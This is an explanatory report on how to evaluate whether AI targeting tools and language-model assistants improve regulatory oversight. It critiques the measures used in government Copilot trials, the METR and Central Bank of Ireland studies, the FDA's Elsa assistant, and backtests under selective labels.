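# Evaluating Whether AI Tools Improve Regulatory Oversight

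## What oversight capacity is and how an AI tool could change it

Regulatory oversight is the work public agencies do to find out whether firms, taxpayers and other organisations follow the law, and to correct those that do not. Food inspectors visit kitchens, tax officials examine returns, environmental officers trace pollution and bank supervisors read loan files. Many agencies now use AI for part of this work. Statistical models rank whom to inspect, image models search satellite pictures, and language models read documents and help draft findings. Whether such a tool improves oversight is an empirical question, and it is easy to use the wrong measures to answer it.

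AI tools appeal to agencies because no agency can inspect every entity it regulates. Ribas and Bermudez (2022), in *Risk-based regulation for all*, note that most regulators can afford to inspect only a small part of the entities they regulate. In the United States, federal environmental inspections fell from nearly 22,000 in 2007 to 12,000 in 2017, according to *Innovations for environmental compliance*, a 2020 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. The brief also cites a 2018 study by Hino, Benami and Brooks, who estimated that machine learning could double the number of water-pollution violations that inspectors detect without more inspections.

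Oversight capacity is how much serious non-compliance an agency can find, correct and deter with the staff and money it has. It depends on results rather than activity, so an agency that doubles its visits without finding or preventing more non-compliance has not increased its capacity.

### The chain from choosing a case to reducing harm

An agency uses its staff and money to choose cases, inspect them, decide whether a rule was broken, and then enforce the decision. If this works, firms change their behaviour and the harm the rule is meant to prevent becomes rarer.

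*Healthcare Facility Inspection of the VA San Diego Healthcare System in California* (2026) is a small, ordinary example from the VA Office of Inspector General. The office is the internal watchdog of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), so it oversees public hospitals rather than private firms, but the steps are the same. Its directors chose the site as part of a programme that inspects each facility about every three years. Inspectors spent three days there in September 2025, walked the wards, interviewed staff and sent all employees a questionnaire. They found dirty ice machines, badly stored oxygen tanks, clean and soiled equipment kept together, and a policy on test results that left out required elements. They judged these against written standards and made four recommendations. By the time the report came out in July 2026, the office had closed three of them as resolved. The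 last step, fewer infections or accidents among patients, is the purpose of the inspection, but the report includes no measurement of it.

The benefit of improving one step can be limited by the capacity of the next. Suppose an agency's lawyers can take on 100 cases a year, and a new tool raises the number of violations that inspectors find from 100 to 150. The agency can still benefit by having its lawyers take the 100 worst cases, but the other 50 have to wait, and the number of cases it enforces each year stays the same.

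### Where AI tools enter the chain

Targeting tools work at the first step, scoring or ranking sites, firms or returns so that the agency can choose which to inspect. France's tax administration has used one kind on a large scale since 2018, matching data in bulk to list returns that look irregular. *La lutte contre la fraude fiscale* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, the French national audit office, found that data-matching was the source of 44% of all tax checks in 2023. Those checks brought in only 13.8% of the duties and penalties, about €2.1 billion, so the average check from any other source brought in roughly five times as much. Revenue per check is a rough measure, since a quick desk check of a small return takes far less work than months in a large company's accounts. Even so, the Cour des comptes concluded that the new strategy had not yet been shown to work, and asked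 for regular evaluations of the lists.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has a more ambitious plan. It sends about $77 billion a year to grantees such as local housing bodies and, according to its acting chief financial officer, Irving Dennis, does not know how they spend it. Bracken (2026), in *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns*, reported in September that HUD intended to collect the invoice or contract behind every payment from a grantee to a vendor and analyse them with AI, and was working towards a launch on 30 September. If the plan works, HUD will no longer have to choose whose invoices to look at, but it will still have to choose which flagged payments a person should investigate, because staff time for investigations will still be limited.

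Image and satellite detectors can help regulators both choose sites and inspect them, because a picture can be a reason to visit and also evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*, Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025) describe a detector they built for Wisconsin. It searches near-daily satellite images for manure that farmers have spread on winter fields, where a thaw can wash it into streams and wells. The state's Department of Natural Resources, which otherwise depends largely on complaints from the public, tried it in February and March 2023. Central staff screened the detections by eye and sent the likely ones to regional specialists, who visited the site or contacted the farm.

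Assistants are language-model tools that help officials search, summarise, draft or review documents. Officials use them between inspecting and deciding. In the San Diego inspection, for example, inspectors preparing the report ran standard prompts in Microsoft's Copilot Chat on interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire answers and their own physical observations, then checked the output against the source material. Graham (2026) publicised the practice in September in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*. The VA Office of Inspector General states that its inspection teams do not use AI as the principal basis for decisions.

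### Accurate, faster, better

People make three different claims for tools like these. The first is that the tool is accurate, meaning that its output agrees with the facts. The second is that it saves time, so staff finish the same task in fewer hours. The third, which matters most, is that it improves oversight, meaning that the agency finds, corrects or deters more serious non-compliance than it would have without the tool. People often treat evidence for either of the first two claims as evidence for the third.

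The Wisconsin trial shows that an accurate model can still give a regulator few violations to act on. An advocacy group, the Environmental Law and Policy Center, tested the same model in the same months as the department. Its volunteers drove about 4,300 miles to check detections from public roads. Both organisations found similar accuracy, and the model's more confident detections were more often right. But the law restricts only some winter spreading. In February and March, farms with 1,000 or more "animal units" (a measure of herd size) generally may not spread liquid manure at all, or solid manure on frozen or snow-covered ground. These bans don't apply to smaller farms or, until 1 February, to large ones. Of the spreading the department confirmed, 82% was not covered by the bans, so at most 18% could lead to enforcement. The department showed limited interest in keeping the tool. The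 advocacy group valued it more, because it wanted to document all winter spreading, legal or not. Rothbacher and colleagues reasonably argue that the model exposed a gap in the law, which is useful for legislators to know.

Accuracy can also mislead when violations are rare. In a hypothetical example, grantees make 1,000,000 payments, of which 5,000 are improper. A payment-checking tool flags 90% of the improper payments (4,500) and wrongly flags 1% of the proper ones (9,950). It correctly classifies about 99% of all payments, yet fewer than a third of its 14,450 flags are for improper payments. The agency's gain then depends on how many flags its staff can review and how much the wrong flags burden the grantees who have to answer them.

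Hours are an input, so saving them improves oversight only if the agency uses them well. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 inspections a year at 30 hours each, and 220 of them find a serious violation. An AI assistant cuts the time spent writing up each inspection by three hours. If the agency puts all the saved hours into more inspections, it can make 1,111 and, at the same rate, find serious violations in about 244. If managers cut posts instead, the agency finds the same 220 for less money, which may be worthwhile but is a saving rather than an increase in oversight. If the agency makes the extra inspections but the assistant's summaries leave out one serious finding in ten and nobody notices, the 244 drop back to about 220.

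The last possibility is the hardest to rule out. Comparing a summary with its sources is a good way to catch unsupported statements, but to catch an omission, someone has to know the sources well enough to notice what is missing. People who expect a system to be right may also check it less (automation complacency, the subject of a later section). The VA Office of Inspector General's report gives no figures for hours saved or findings missed, so it is evidence that the tool was used carefully, but not yet that it had an effect. The report also discloses that a liaison at the hospital selected the employees whom the inspectors interviewed. No AI assistant could fix this weakness, because even a flawless summary of the interviews would carry the same bias.

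It is even less clear what improvement HUD is claiming. Dennis called the pilot, on 10 grantees, a "great success". That could mean that the software read invoices correctly, that reviewers worked faster, or that HUD caught improper payments it would otherwise have missed, and each would need different evidence. In a critical newsletter article, *HUD is Planning on Hobbling Federal Financial Assistance for Housing*, Hanes (2026) puts the number of pilot grantees at nine and notes that HUD had not made the results public. HUD expects the reporting rules to reach about 30,000 grantees and to cost them $8.8 million a year in total, or just under $300 each. Hanes thinks this estimate is far too low, partly because it leaves out the subcontractors and vendors who must also supply records. An evaluation of whether oversight improved would have to weigh such costs against whatever the tool finds.

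### An agency with 10,000 sites

This section and later ones use an invented agency to illustrate the measures that evaluators use. The agency regulates 10,000 sites, 800 of which are in serious violation, and can make 1,000 inspections a year. To keep the example simple, its inspectors always spot the violation when they visit a violating site.

| How the agency chooses | Inspections | Violators found | Hit rate | Recall | Violators missed |
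|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | about 80 | 8% | 10% | 720 |
| Officials' judgement | 1,000 | 220 | 22% | 27.5% | 580 |
| Targeting tool | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 50% | 400 |
| Same tool, top 300 sites only | 300 | 180 | 60% | 22.5% | 620 |

The base rate is the share of regulated sites that are in serious violation, here 800 out of 10,000, or 8%. The hit rate, which machine-learning researchers call precision, is the share of inspections that find a serious violation. Recall is the share of all serious violations that the agency finds. A false negative is a violation that the tool, the inspector or both miss. Under the simplifying assumption, every false negative in the table is at a site that nobody visited, but in practice inspectors also miss some violations at sites they visit.

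A short formula ties these together:

recall = share of sites inspected × hit rate ÷ base rate

The targeting tool's recall is therefore 10% × 40% ÷ 8% = 50%. Random selection has a hit rate equal to the base rate, so its recall is the share of sites inspected. A hit rate therefore means little without the base rate. SIEPR reports that when the US Environmental Protection Agency evaluated a random sample of towns with combined storm and waste sewers in the early 2000s, 61% failed to maintain the minimum controls on overflows. Inspecting those towns at random would have produced a 61% hit rate. In the invented agency, where the base rate is 8%, a 61% hit rate would be more than seven times what random selection achieves.

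The bottom row of the table shows how an agency can improve its hit rate while its oversight gets worse. A useful ranking puts the likeliest violators at the top, so inspections near the top find violators more often than those further down. Here the top 300 sites yield 180 violators and the next 700 yield 220. If the agency stops after 300 inspections, its hit rate rises from 40% to 60% with no change in the tool, but its recall falls from 50% to 22.5%. The agency could truthfully report that its hit rate had nearly tripled from the 22% its officials achieved by their own judgement, even though it now finds fewer violators than they did with 1,000 inspections.

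Of the last three columns, the hit rate is the only one that an agency can calculate from its own files. The agency learns the outcome only for the cases it chose to inspect (the problem of selective labels), so it does not know that there are 800 violators and cannot calculate recall. The French tax lists have the same problem. In 2023, 65% of the income-tax cases on them led to a reassessment. This hit rate looks good, but the Cour des comptes points out that judging the performance of tax control means comparing its results with the tax gap, the difference between the tax due and the tax collected. France has no solid estimate of that gap, and work on one began only in 2022, for VAT.

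Even recall gives all serious violations equal weight. Ribas and Bermudez describe risk-based regulation as weighing both the probability and the consequences of non-compliance. An agency that does this may rightly accept a lower hit rate to visit the sites where a failure would kill people.

### Compared with what

The table compares methods for the same agency in the same year, but a real agency cannot repeat a year with a different method. Saying that a tool improved oversight means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, or what would have happened in the same period without the tool. Evaluators usually substitute the previous year, which is a poor comparison because agencies seldom change only their software.

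French tax inspectors reassessed €17.4 billion in tax in 2024, only 8% more than the €16.1 billion in 2015, while total tax receipts grew by 44%. Data-matching spread over this period, but these figures don't show whether it helped, because the administration also lost inspection staff, gained large amounts of new data from banks and online platforms, and moved from on-site audits to desk checks. Without data-matching, the results might have been much worse or much the same.

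HUD will have a similar difficulty if it judges its tool by comparing years. *Watchdog links HUD workforce cuts to delayed tech services* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that HUD's staff shrank by 29% in 2025. With fewer people to follow up suspicious invoices, a real benefit of the tool could be hidden. A rule requiring grantees to submit every invoice could also uncover waste that a clerk with a spreadsheet would have found without the tool.

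The invented agency shows how large the error can be. Last year its officials made 1,000 inspections and found 220 violators. This year it buys the targeting tool but loses staff, and can make only 700 inspections. For simplicity, assume the hit rates stay fixed at 22% without the tool and 40% with it. The agency then finds 280 violators, 60 more than last year. But without the tool, officials would have found only 154 in 700 inspections, so the tool's true effect is 126, more than double the year-on-year gain. If the agency had instead gained staff and made 1,300 inspections with a tool that had no effect, it would have found 286 violators, and the rise of 66 could have been wrongly attributed to the tool.

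## What trials of AI assistants in government offices have measured

Governments have tested AI assistants mainly on general office staff, and have mainly measured how much time those staff think they save. The best-known trials used Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language-model assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. Their headline figures are hard to interpret without knowing who received the tool, which comparison group the evaluators used, and how they measured the time saved.

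### The British Copilot trials

The largest trial ran from October to December 2024. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 12 public organisations gave Copilot licences to 20,000 employees, and 7,115 users answered a survey near the end. They estimated how much time Copilot saved them each day by choosing a band, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts took the midpoint of each band, counted the top band as 60 minutes, and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 days a year.

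The trial relied on self-reported time savings, with no timing of actual work and no comparison group. The UK government still put the estimated saving in the headline of a press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, and a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), called the methodology robust. The Government Digital Service was more careful, and advised readers to consider self-reported savings alongside other research.

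The people who answered the survey probably used Copilot more than those who didn't. Only 2% of respondents said they had never used it, while about a fifth of licence holders showed no activity in a typical 30-day period. If everyone who skipped the survey had saved no time, the average saving across all 20,000 would have been about nine minutes instead of 26. That assumption is surely too pessimistic, but it shows how much the average depends on who replied.

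One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, also ran its own, more detailed evaluation. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) reports that the department gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to staff picked at random. Users averaged 72 Copilot actions each over 63 working days, or just over one a day, according to Microsoft's usage records. For the average user to save 26 minutes a day, each action would have to save about 23 minutes. Copilot could save that much time on a long report, but not on most emails.

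The department asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week. It received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%, and 82% of them came from volunteers. That works out to a response rate of roughly 35% among volunteers and about 18% among randomly chosen staff. The department found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups and did not weight its results. But this test could compare only people who had replied, and most of the randomly chosen staff had not.

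The department also did not compare the staff it picked at random with similar staff whom the same draw passed over. Doing so would have given it a real counterfactual for about 300 people at little extra cost.

In the diaries, staff recorded how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. In an unusual and useful correction, the department counted all the time spent as a loss if the user discarded the output or did the task only because Copilot was available. For example, someone might spend half an hour generating an image that they guess would have taken two hours to make by hand. The uncorrected saving is an hour and a half, but if they would never have made the image without Copilot, the corrected figure is a loss of half an hour.

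| Task | Mean hours saved, uncorrected | Mean hours saved, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting written documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing written documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The correction may understate an assistant's value to an inspectorate. If the assistant lets an inspector cross-check a file that nobody previously had time to read, this method counts the work as a loss, although the agency may want exactly that work. The diaries don't show whether new work was useful.

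The department also watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A second analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, against nearly 42 for the others, and scored higher for accuracy (4 out of 5 against 2.5). They were slower and less accurate at data analysis in Excel, although the diaries had recorded a time saving for this kind of work. They made presentation slides about eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. With so few people, one slow or careless participant could account for any of these gaps. Still, recording only the time taken is risky, because it would have missed the lower accuracy of the Copilot users' slides.

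The department found no robust evidence that the time saved made its staff more productive. It had collected little data on this, so the effect is better described as unknown than as zero. Colleagues without licences noticed no improvement. Some users said they spent the saved time on policy work, while others attended training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which administers benefits and state pensions, added a comparison group in its trial of Copilot (DWP, 2026). It gave licences to 3,549 head-office staff, first come, first served, often on a manager's or colleague's recommendation. In February and March 2025 it surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users from similar grades and business areas. It compared the two groups' answers about eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information, and estimated that Copilot saved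 users 19 minutes a day.

This estimate depends heavily on the adjustment for interest in AI. The raw difference between the groups was 10 minutes, and it was still only 10 to 12 after the analysts accounted for grade, gender, age, job and health. Adding interest in AI raised it to 19. DWP argues that people who are keen on AI tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, so a raw comparison understates the saving. This may be right, but DWP had no baseline from before the trial, and asked users to recall their initial interest after they had already used the tool. A good experience could have changed how they remembered it. The two groups also differed more in initial interest than in any other characteristic, so the statistical model had a large difference to correct for.

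It is also unclear what the 19 minutes refers to. DWP's estimates for the eight tasks range from 9 minutes a day for summarising meetings to 26 for searching. They average 19 minutes but add up to 155. If these estimates were all correct, someone who did all eight tasks would save more than two and a half hours a day, yet only 30% of users said they saved more than one hour. The headline figure therefore looks like an average per task, although DWP presents it as a saving per day. For scheduling meetings, one of the eight tasks, DWP estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day, but in the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, scheduling with Copilot took more than half an hour longer each time.

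### The Australian trials

Australia ran its government-wide Copilot trial from January to June 2024, with more than 5,765 licences. The Digital Transformation Agency coordinated the trial and let agencies nominate the participants. Staff estimated that Copilot saved them about an hour a day on summarising information and another hour on first drafts. The average estimates for all nine activities in the survey add up to more than six hours, most of a working day. Different numbers of people answered for each activity, so the total does not describe any real person's day, but it suggests that respondents were not estimating carefully. The Digital Transformation Agency warned that the figures were probably an upper bound, because they are based on the assumption that staff do each task every day.

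Many of the Australian participants also feared that Copilot had invented facts, so they checked its output carefully, in some cases reading the whole document again. Estimates can easily omit this checking time. Between 3% and 7% of respondents, depending on the activity, said that Copilot added time, and the share was highest for slides. Checking would probably take longer in an inspectorate, where a firm may challenge every sentence of a finding.

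The Australian Treasury joined the trial late and commissioned a separate evaluation of its 218 volunteers, who used Copilot for 14 weeks from May 2024. *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) found no clear evidence that Copilot improved the department's work, and openly states that it had no counterfactual and did not measure time saved. It calculated that a mid-level official would need to move only about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value tasks to cover the cost of a licence. That figure is a break-even point, not a measured result, and it values time at the official's salary regardless of what the official produces.

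Before Treasury's Copilot trial, 75% of participants thought the tool could support up to half of their tasks, but afterwards 59% said it gave little or no help, according to iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain*. The true share may be higher, because the evaluators suspected that people who disliked Copilot had stopped answering surveys.

Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, ran a smaller and more informative trial in 2024. Ten of its staff and a language model, Llama 2, summarised the same documents, and reviewers scored the summaries without knowing that AI had written any of them. According to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, the human summaries scored 81% and the model's 47%. The model was especially bad at finding references to ASIC in a long document, a task close to what a regulator would want it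 to do. ASIC expected later models to do better, according to Information Age, and they have. But blind scoring of finished work is still a better test than asking users whether their work has improved.

### Why estimates of time saved can be badly wrong

People who report that an AI tool saved them time are comparing how long a task took with their guess of how long it would have taken without the tool. That guess gets harder to make as they forget how they used to work or take on tasks they never did by hand.

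Software development provides the clearest evidence of how badly people can misjudge the time AI saves them. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 experienced open-source developers working on 246 real tasks from their to-do lists. It decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer), yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

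METR repeated the trial with later tools. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) thinks that AI probably did speed up developers by late 2025, and that the true gain could be much larger among the developers and tasks missing from the experiment. People who expect a large benefit from AI are reluctant to risk working without it, so a trial misses the cases where the tool may help most. METR is therefore changing its design. Agencies could run their randomised trials early, before staff come to depend on the tool.

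Self-reports have not become easier to trust as the tools have improved. In a later survey, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much the value of their work increased were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The British government estimated from a trial with more than 1,000 technical staff that AI saves programmers 56 minutes a day (Markson, 2025, *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*). That estimate may be about right, but METR's experience is a good reason to ask how the evaluators measured it.

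A trial that compares officials with and without a licence for an AI tool could make the tool look less useful than it is, because many of those without a licence are likely to be using a free chatbot. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public-sector workers. In Britain, 55% had used generative AI at work, but only 36% said that their organisation had adopted AI. Such a trial measures the benefit of the licence, which may be much smaller than the benefit of using AI.

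### A randomised trial at a financial regulator

The Central Bank of Ireland, which supervises the country's banks and insurers, ran the trial most relevant to oversight. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context*, registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 143 staff, about 7% of the workforce. Each participant chose a task involving either documents or data, and first completed an unaided version to show their starting level. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to do the main task with or without a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The markers did not know who had used the tool.

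In the documents task, staff answered questions about an insurer's report on its solvency and financial condition. Those with the tool scored 2.21 out of 4 on average, 17% higher than the control group's 1.89, and took 33 minutes instead of 50. In the data task, staff answered questions about a large insurance dataset. Those with the tool scored 32.3 out of 40, 12% lower than the control group's 36.5, and took about the same time (33.5 minutes against 32.5).

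The 17% quality gain on documents is probably overstated. Some questions could reasonably be answered with a plain "yes" or "no", but the marking scheme gave such answers 0 or 1. On two of these questions, 35% and 25% of the control group gave such answers, compared with under 5% of the group with the tool, which tended to produce longer text. Part of the gain may therefore reflect longer answers rather than better understanding. Accounting for participants' backgrounds and starting scores reduces it to about 12%. About a quarter of participants also dropped out, and those who finished reported their own times. However, they did not have to guess how long they would have taken without the tool, because the control group supplied that figure.

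Less expert staff might not have shown the same loss on data work. Staff chose their own task, and the data group included many skilled analysts, who had little to gain from help. However, the members of that group who had made mistakes on the unaided test did no better with the tool. On documents, the people whose initial performance was in the lower half gained the most.

The tool helped most when the answer was in one section of the document, but staff who used it did worse when a good answer required information from throughout the report. This difference may be the most useful finding for a supervisor, because much of supervision involves connecting information from different sections, such as noticing that the risks an insurer describes in one chapter do not fit the capital it reports in another. An average over all questions could show a gain even if the tool made staff worse at finding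 such problems.

### Newer tools and newer trials

Much stronger models have since replaced the assistants in these trials, so the measured time savings and scores are out of date. An agency choosing a tool now should not plan on saving 26 minutes a day, or assume that the tool will make data analysis worse. The design faults still matter, because they would also weaken a trial of a newer model if it used volunteers who were not typical of their colleagues or relied on guesses instead of measurements. Publication dates can make the results seem more current than they are. DWP published its evaluation in January 2026 and Esnaashari and colleagues theirs in November 2026, but both collected their data in early 2025.

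Work from 2026 is more varied, but little of it comes from regulators. England's Department for Education spent three months testing whether an assistant could help its experts answer generalist colleagues' questions faster and still accurately. dxw, a contractor that worked on the experiment, reports in *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026) that the assistant was useful at some times and not at others. This mixed result is believable, especially because dxw had an interest in reporting good news, but it gives another agency little information to use in planning.

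Outside government, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 1,174 adults who solved a workplace-style business problem with or without an assistant, and then completed a follow-up without AI. People who used the assistant intensively did well on the main task however little effort they made themselves. They did substantially better on the follow-up only if they had also worked hard on the main task. An official with a good AI-assisted report may therefore understand the case poorly, which matters when the firm appeals. (A later section deals with the related worry that reviewers lose their skills.)

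### Elsa at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and inspects the factories that make them, has given all its staff an AI assistant called Elsa. When it launched Elsa in June 2025, the agency said employees were already using it to speed up reviews of clinical trial protocols, shorten scientific evaluations and identify high-priority inspection targets. The next month, CNN reported that FDA employees had seen Elsa cite nonexistent studies and misrepresent real ones.

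These accounts could both be true, because an assistant can save time on many files and invent a study in a few. Neither the launch claims nor the employees' anecdotes show how often each happens. A reviewer who catches an invented study loses some time checking it, but an undetected one could affect a decision about a medicine.

In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0 for staff ranging from scientific reviewers to the investigators who carry out inspections. MeriTalk reported that the new version can analyse data, generate documents, search the web and run custom agents. The agency also merged more than 40 data sources into a platform called HALO and began connecting it to Elsa. RAPS reported that this connection lets staff query the agency's data without uploading documents for each chat. This may well make Elsa more useful, and it would remove one source of error, since staff would no longer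 have to find and upload the right file. But the FDA does not appear to have published an evaluation of any version of Elsa that measures errors, review times or the quality of decisions against a comparison group. It also does not seem to have published evidence for the claim about inspection targets. That claim would need the tests for targeting tools described in the next two sections.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an experiment with a design suitable for evaluating AI tools in regulatory oversight. It took place at ICML, a large machine-learning conference where expert reviewers judge whether research papers are sound. The researchers randomly assigned willing reviewers to either a conservative rule on using language models (1,008 people) or a permissive one (912 people). Because 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group, the researchers could compare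 reviews of the same paper, which removes the problem that some files are harder than others.

The FDA could do the same with a sample of past applications whose problems it already knows. It could give each file to two reviewers, only one of whom may use Elsa, and count the known problems each finds and the false statements each makes. Duplicating the work would be expensive, but a few hundred files might be enough to detect large differences. If Elsa can search the agency's databases, it may retrieve the original reviewer's conclusions, so the FDA would have to block access to them.

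### From minutes saved to violations found

If we take the British estimate of 26 minutes saved per day at face value, an agency with 100 inspectors would save about 9,530 hours over 220 working days. If managers redirected half of that time to inspections, and each inspection took 40 hours, the agency could carry out about 119 more. If inspectors found a serious violation in 15% of these, that would be about 18 more violations detected.

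In general:

extra violations found = hours saved × share redeployed ÷ hours per inspection × hit rate of the extra inspections

The last term is the marginal hit rate, which is usually below the average because agencies visit the likeliest violators first. Suppose the same agency already makes 2,500 inspections a year with a hit rate of 22%, and so finds 550 violations. The table changes one assumption at a time.

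| Assumption changed | Net change in violations found |
|---|---|
| None | +18 |
| Inspectors save 9 minutes a day, not 26 | +6 |
| An inspection takes 60 hours, not 40 | +12 |
| The extra inspections have a hit rate of 22%, not 15% | +26 |
| Managers redeploy 10% of the time, not half | +4 |
| Managers redeploy none of the time | 0 |
| Inspectors miss one in 20 of the violations they used to find | about −10 |

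Because the terms are multiplied together, halving any of the benefits halves the result. The most important assumption is therefore the one with the widest plausible range. An agency can look up how long its inspections take and estimate the marginal hit rate from its least promising recent cases. It usually knows much less about the share of time that managers redeploy, which could be anywhere from none to nearly all.

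The trials give only indirect evidence of how much of the saved time went into agencies' core work. In the Australian trial, about 40% of participants said they could move time to higher-value work. Among the DWP users who saved time, 89% said they spent it on other work tasks. Neither figure shows how many hours went into core work, and for most inspectors "other work" includes a lot besides inspections. In Esnaashari and colleagues' survey, 79% of AI users said AI had made them more productive, but only 29% said it had raised what their employer expected of them. An agency is unlikely to get many more inspections if nobody asks for them. Small savings are also hard to combine. An inspector can't visit a factory in 26 minutes between meetings, so managers have to reorganise schedules and raise inspection targets if the saved time is to be used for visits.

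The 18 extra violations equal about 3% of the existing 550, so the gain would also disappear if inspectors overlooked one in 30 of the violations they used to catch. An ordinary comparison of hit rates would not detect this. An agency would need more than 50,000 inspections in each group to distinguish a 22% hit rate from one about 3% lower in relative terms, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. It would learn far more by having second inspectors re-examine a sample of the same files and sites without the assistant.

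## Testing a targeting tool on past inspection records

The cheapest test of a targeting tool is a backtest, in which analysts run the model on past records without changing any real inspections. An agency can often do this in a few weeks with files it already has. If the tool does badly, the agency avoids paying for a field trial. A good result is harder to interpret because the records hold no outcomes for sites that nobody inspected, a problem known as selective labels.

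### How a backtest works

Suppose the invented agency with 10,000 sites has inspection records for 2019 to 2024. Its analysts decide what counts as a hit, such as a serious violation, and train a model on the inspections from 2019 to 2023. The model then scores all 10,000 sites using only what the agency knew on 1 January 2024. The analysts list the 1,000 highest-scoring sites, as many as the agency can inspect in a year, and look up what inspectors found there during 2024. They compare those findings with the 220 violators that officials found that year using their own judgement.

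Analysts should train the model on earlier years and test it on later ones. If they instead shuffle all the records and test the model on a random fifth, it trains on some 2024 records before predicting others from the same year, so the test doesn't measure how well the model works after firms or rules change. Later information can also leak into the test. For example, inspectors might add a "follow-up required" code to a site's file only after a bad inspection. A model that uses this code will do very well in the test but will be much less useful in January, when no inspector has yet added the code for that year. Analysts should also test a simple rule, such as revisiting last year's violators first, because a complicated model that only matches the rule isn't worth buying.

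The definition of a hit affects which sites rank highest. Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021) compared environmental risk models that predict an amount (regression) with models that predict whether something happens (classification). The classification models shifted attention towards facilities in more rural and white areas. A backtest can't show which outcome an agency should choose, because each model will tend to do best on the one it was trained to predict.

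### Sites that nobody inspected

In the invented agency's backtest, officials had visited 400 of the 1,000 sites the model ranked highest in 2024 and found violations at 160 of them, but had not visited the other 600. The tool's hit rate would have been 16% (160 in 1,000) if all 600 were compliant and 76% (760 in 1,000) if all 600 were in violation. The records alone cannot narrow these worst-case bounds.

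In general:

lowest possible hit rate = violators found among the tool's choices ÷ number of choices

highest possible hit rate = (violators found + choices nobody inspected) ÷ number of choices

The gap between the two, here 60 percentage points, equals the share of the tool's choices that nobody inspected. More years of records won't shrink the gap if officials keep skipping the same kinds of site.

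*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed whether the model was right when it would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, but there was no outcome to check when it would have granted a loan that the officer had refused.

The 40% hit rate at the 400 inspected sites may not apply to all 1,000, because officials may have known things that the model did not. Suppose the model gives high scores to old metal-plating workshops, but inspectors know from local contacts which of them have replaced their leaking tanks, and skip those. The high-scoring sites that nobody inspected would then be cleaner than the ones in the records. If only 5% of those 600 sites were in violation, the tool would have found 190 violators in all, and its true hit rate would be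 19%, which is worse than the officials' 22%.

The bias can also go the other way. Officials may avoid remote sites because of the travel, and firms that never see an inspector may become careless. If 60% of the 600 were in violation, the true hit rate would be 52%, and the shortcut would understate it. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment* reports that a backtest of a US model for hazardous waste inspections predicted a 46% rise in the hit rate, while a later field test found a 79% rise. The backtest seems to have underestimated the improvement.

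The comparison depends only on the sites where the tool and the officials disagree, since both would visit the 400 sites they have in common. The officials found 60 violators at the 600 sites that only they chose. The tool therefore beats them if more than 60 of the 600 sites that only the tool chose, or 10%, are in violation. The workshop example shows how a tool could fall short of this even with a 40% hit rate among its inspected choices.

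Statisticians often correct for selection by giving more weight to inspected sites that resemble the uninspected ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that such corrections often fail, even when officials have no information beyond what is in the records. One reason is that if officials never inspect a certain kind of site, there are no sites of that kind to weight. The paper proposes filling in some of the missing outcomes where experts' decisions are consistent. For example, if all officials skip a certain kind of site, analysts could treat those sites as compliant. This is reasonable if the officials are right, but if they all make the same mistake, the analysts will copy it into the data.

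### Using differences between officials

Some officials inspect a larger share of their sites than others, and this can narrow the range. Suppose the agency had divided its sites between two officials by lottery. The first official inspects 40 of every 100 high-scoring sites in their group and finds 16 violators, which gives the same range as before, 16% to 76%. The second inspects 80 of every 100 and finds 32, which gives a range of 32% to 52%. The lottery should give both groups about the same share of violators, so the narrower range applies to both, apart from chance differences. This whole range is above the officials' 22%, so the backtest would favour the tool.

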